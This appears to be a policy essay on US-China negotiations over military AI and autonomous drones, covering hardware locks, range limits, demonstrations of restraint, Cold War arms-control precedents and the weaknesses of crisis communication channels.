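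Hardware is harder to change in secret than software. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks that prevent them from exploding unless someone enters a code. A similar lock could sit between a drone's processor and its warhead and stay closed until a person sent a coded signal. Inspectors could examine the lock and seal it, and a broken seal at the next visit would be evidence of cheating.

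But jamming could block the signal, so the lock would take away an autonomous drone's main advantage. In a long war, crews on both sides would be tempted to remove it. Locks make more sense for large missiles and uncrewed warships, because there are few enough of them to inspect and they are dangerous enough to justify giving up that advantage.

Limits on hardware could also restrict what a weapon can do without regulating its software. A drone that can fly only 40 kilometers cannot start a battle 500 kilometers away, whatever software it runs. China could check the range of Taiwan's drones by studying captured ones, and the United States could do the same with China's.

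### Demonstrating restraint

A government can also demonstrate its weapons' safeguards to its rival. It might invite foreign officers to an exercise in which operators order a swarm to stop, or let a drone that has lost contact return home where the other side's radar can track it.

Suppose Beijing thinks American boats are equally likely to run aggressive software, which would open fire in 20 percent of close encounters, or cautious software, which never would. If ten encounters pass without a shot, Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance that the software is aggressive from 50 percent to about 10 percent. Beijing could gather this evidence by watching the boats, so the United States would not have to reveal any code.

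But the boats could have a different setting for war, and Beijing would learn little about how they behave in that setting from ten uneventful encounters in peacetime. Demonstrations are therefore better at preventing accidental clashes than at reassuring a country that fears a planned attack.

Rivals can also match each other's restraint without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, including those on ships. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side had inspectors to check the result, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Still, thousands of weapons left service, probably much faster than a treaty would have allowed.

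### Would a leader and a follower both agree?

If China led in military AI, it would have some reason to share information with the United States. Its lead would deter American leaders only if they knew about it, and in the bargaining model, the two sides can still reach a settlement if both measure the lead correctly. China would also suffer if American weapons malfunctioned or if a frightened president launched nuclear missiles after a false alarm. In the early 1960s, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, American officials publicly described the new coded locks on their weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

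Limits on its own weapons would be harder for China to accept. Suppose a human-control rule would lower the chance of an accidental nuclear war from 4 percent to 2 percent, but China would lose military advantage that it values at 15 units. If China values avoiding such a war at 1,000 units, the rule is worth 20 units and China should agree. But if Chinese leaders trusted their software and thought the rule would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, they would value the rule at 5 units and refuse it. Overconfidence in its software would therefore lead China to reject rules that would benefit it.

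The United States, which leads now, has behaved similarly. It agreed to the AI channel in September, but ChinaTechNews reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said competition with China would not affect the agreement on military AI, although he also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

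A trailing United States would benefit from rules that slow combat, such as requiring approval before firing, because they would offset some of China's advantage in speed. China would have the opposite interest. The United States would also worry about Chinese cheating, because a side that secretly stopped waiting for approval could win the opening battle before its opponent had proof.

The United States might also resist inspections. Chinese officials have long argued that a country with a much smaller nuclear arsenal cannot safely be as open as one with a large arsenal, because secrecy helps its weapons survive an attack. The Pentagon would probably make the same argument if American forces came to depend on decoys and hidden launchers.

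The Cold War suggests that unequal powers can agree on communication and conduct before they can agree on limits on weapons. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy that would have stopped it from building a bomb while the United States still had some. In 1963 the two countries set up a hotline, although the United States had about six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

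The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an exception that might encourage a country that has fallen behind. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles and agreed to destroy more than twice as many as the United States. But the United States had something to trade, because it had already deployed missiles in Europe that Moscow badly wanted removed. If the United States fell behind China in military AI, it could offer to relax its chip restrictions in exchange for limits on Chinese drones, provided China still needed the chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because it is trying to build its own supply.

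### The case against relying on talks

Skeptics can point to several failures of crisis communication. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In August 2022 China canceled several military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

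These failures were partly political. Chinese officials have argued that crisis channels make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which Beijing wants to discourage. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have decided what happened. A battle between autonomous forces could be over before those officers are allowed to speak.

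One way around this problem is a message that needs no reply. If a navy's drone malfunctioned, the navy could automatically send the drone's position and a warning that it was out of control, and the other side's software could keep its own boats away. But each side would have to protect the system against forged messages.

A government could also use talks to gain time. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. China or the United States could likewise sign an agreement on autonomous weapons and secretly break it. Washington might fear that a leading China was talking about human control only to keep American forces slow, while Beijing might fear that Washington wanted a pause to catch up.

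Skeptics also doubt that this year's summits have achieved much. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the three meetings, while Xi's position in the world improved.

The danger of giving a rival time through talks depends on what each country would have to stop doing. A rule about how close drones may fly to a ship does not delay either country's weapons programs, so a government would gain little by dragging out talks about it. A ban on attacks without human approval could do much more harm than the drone rule if only one side obeyed it. The United States and China should therefore both be more willing to sign agreements like the drone rule without inspections.

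Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Signing the military memorandum there would be more useful than another general promise about human control, especially if it specified which officers must answer a call and how quickly. The two militaries could then test the arrangement with regular practice calls before a crisis.
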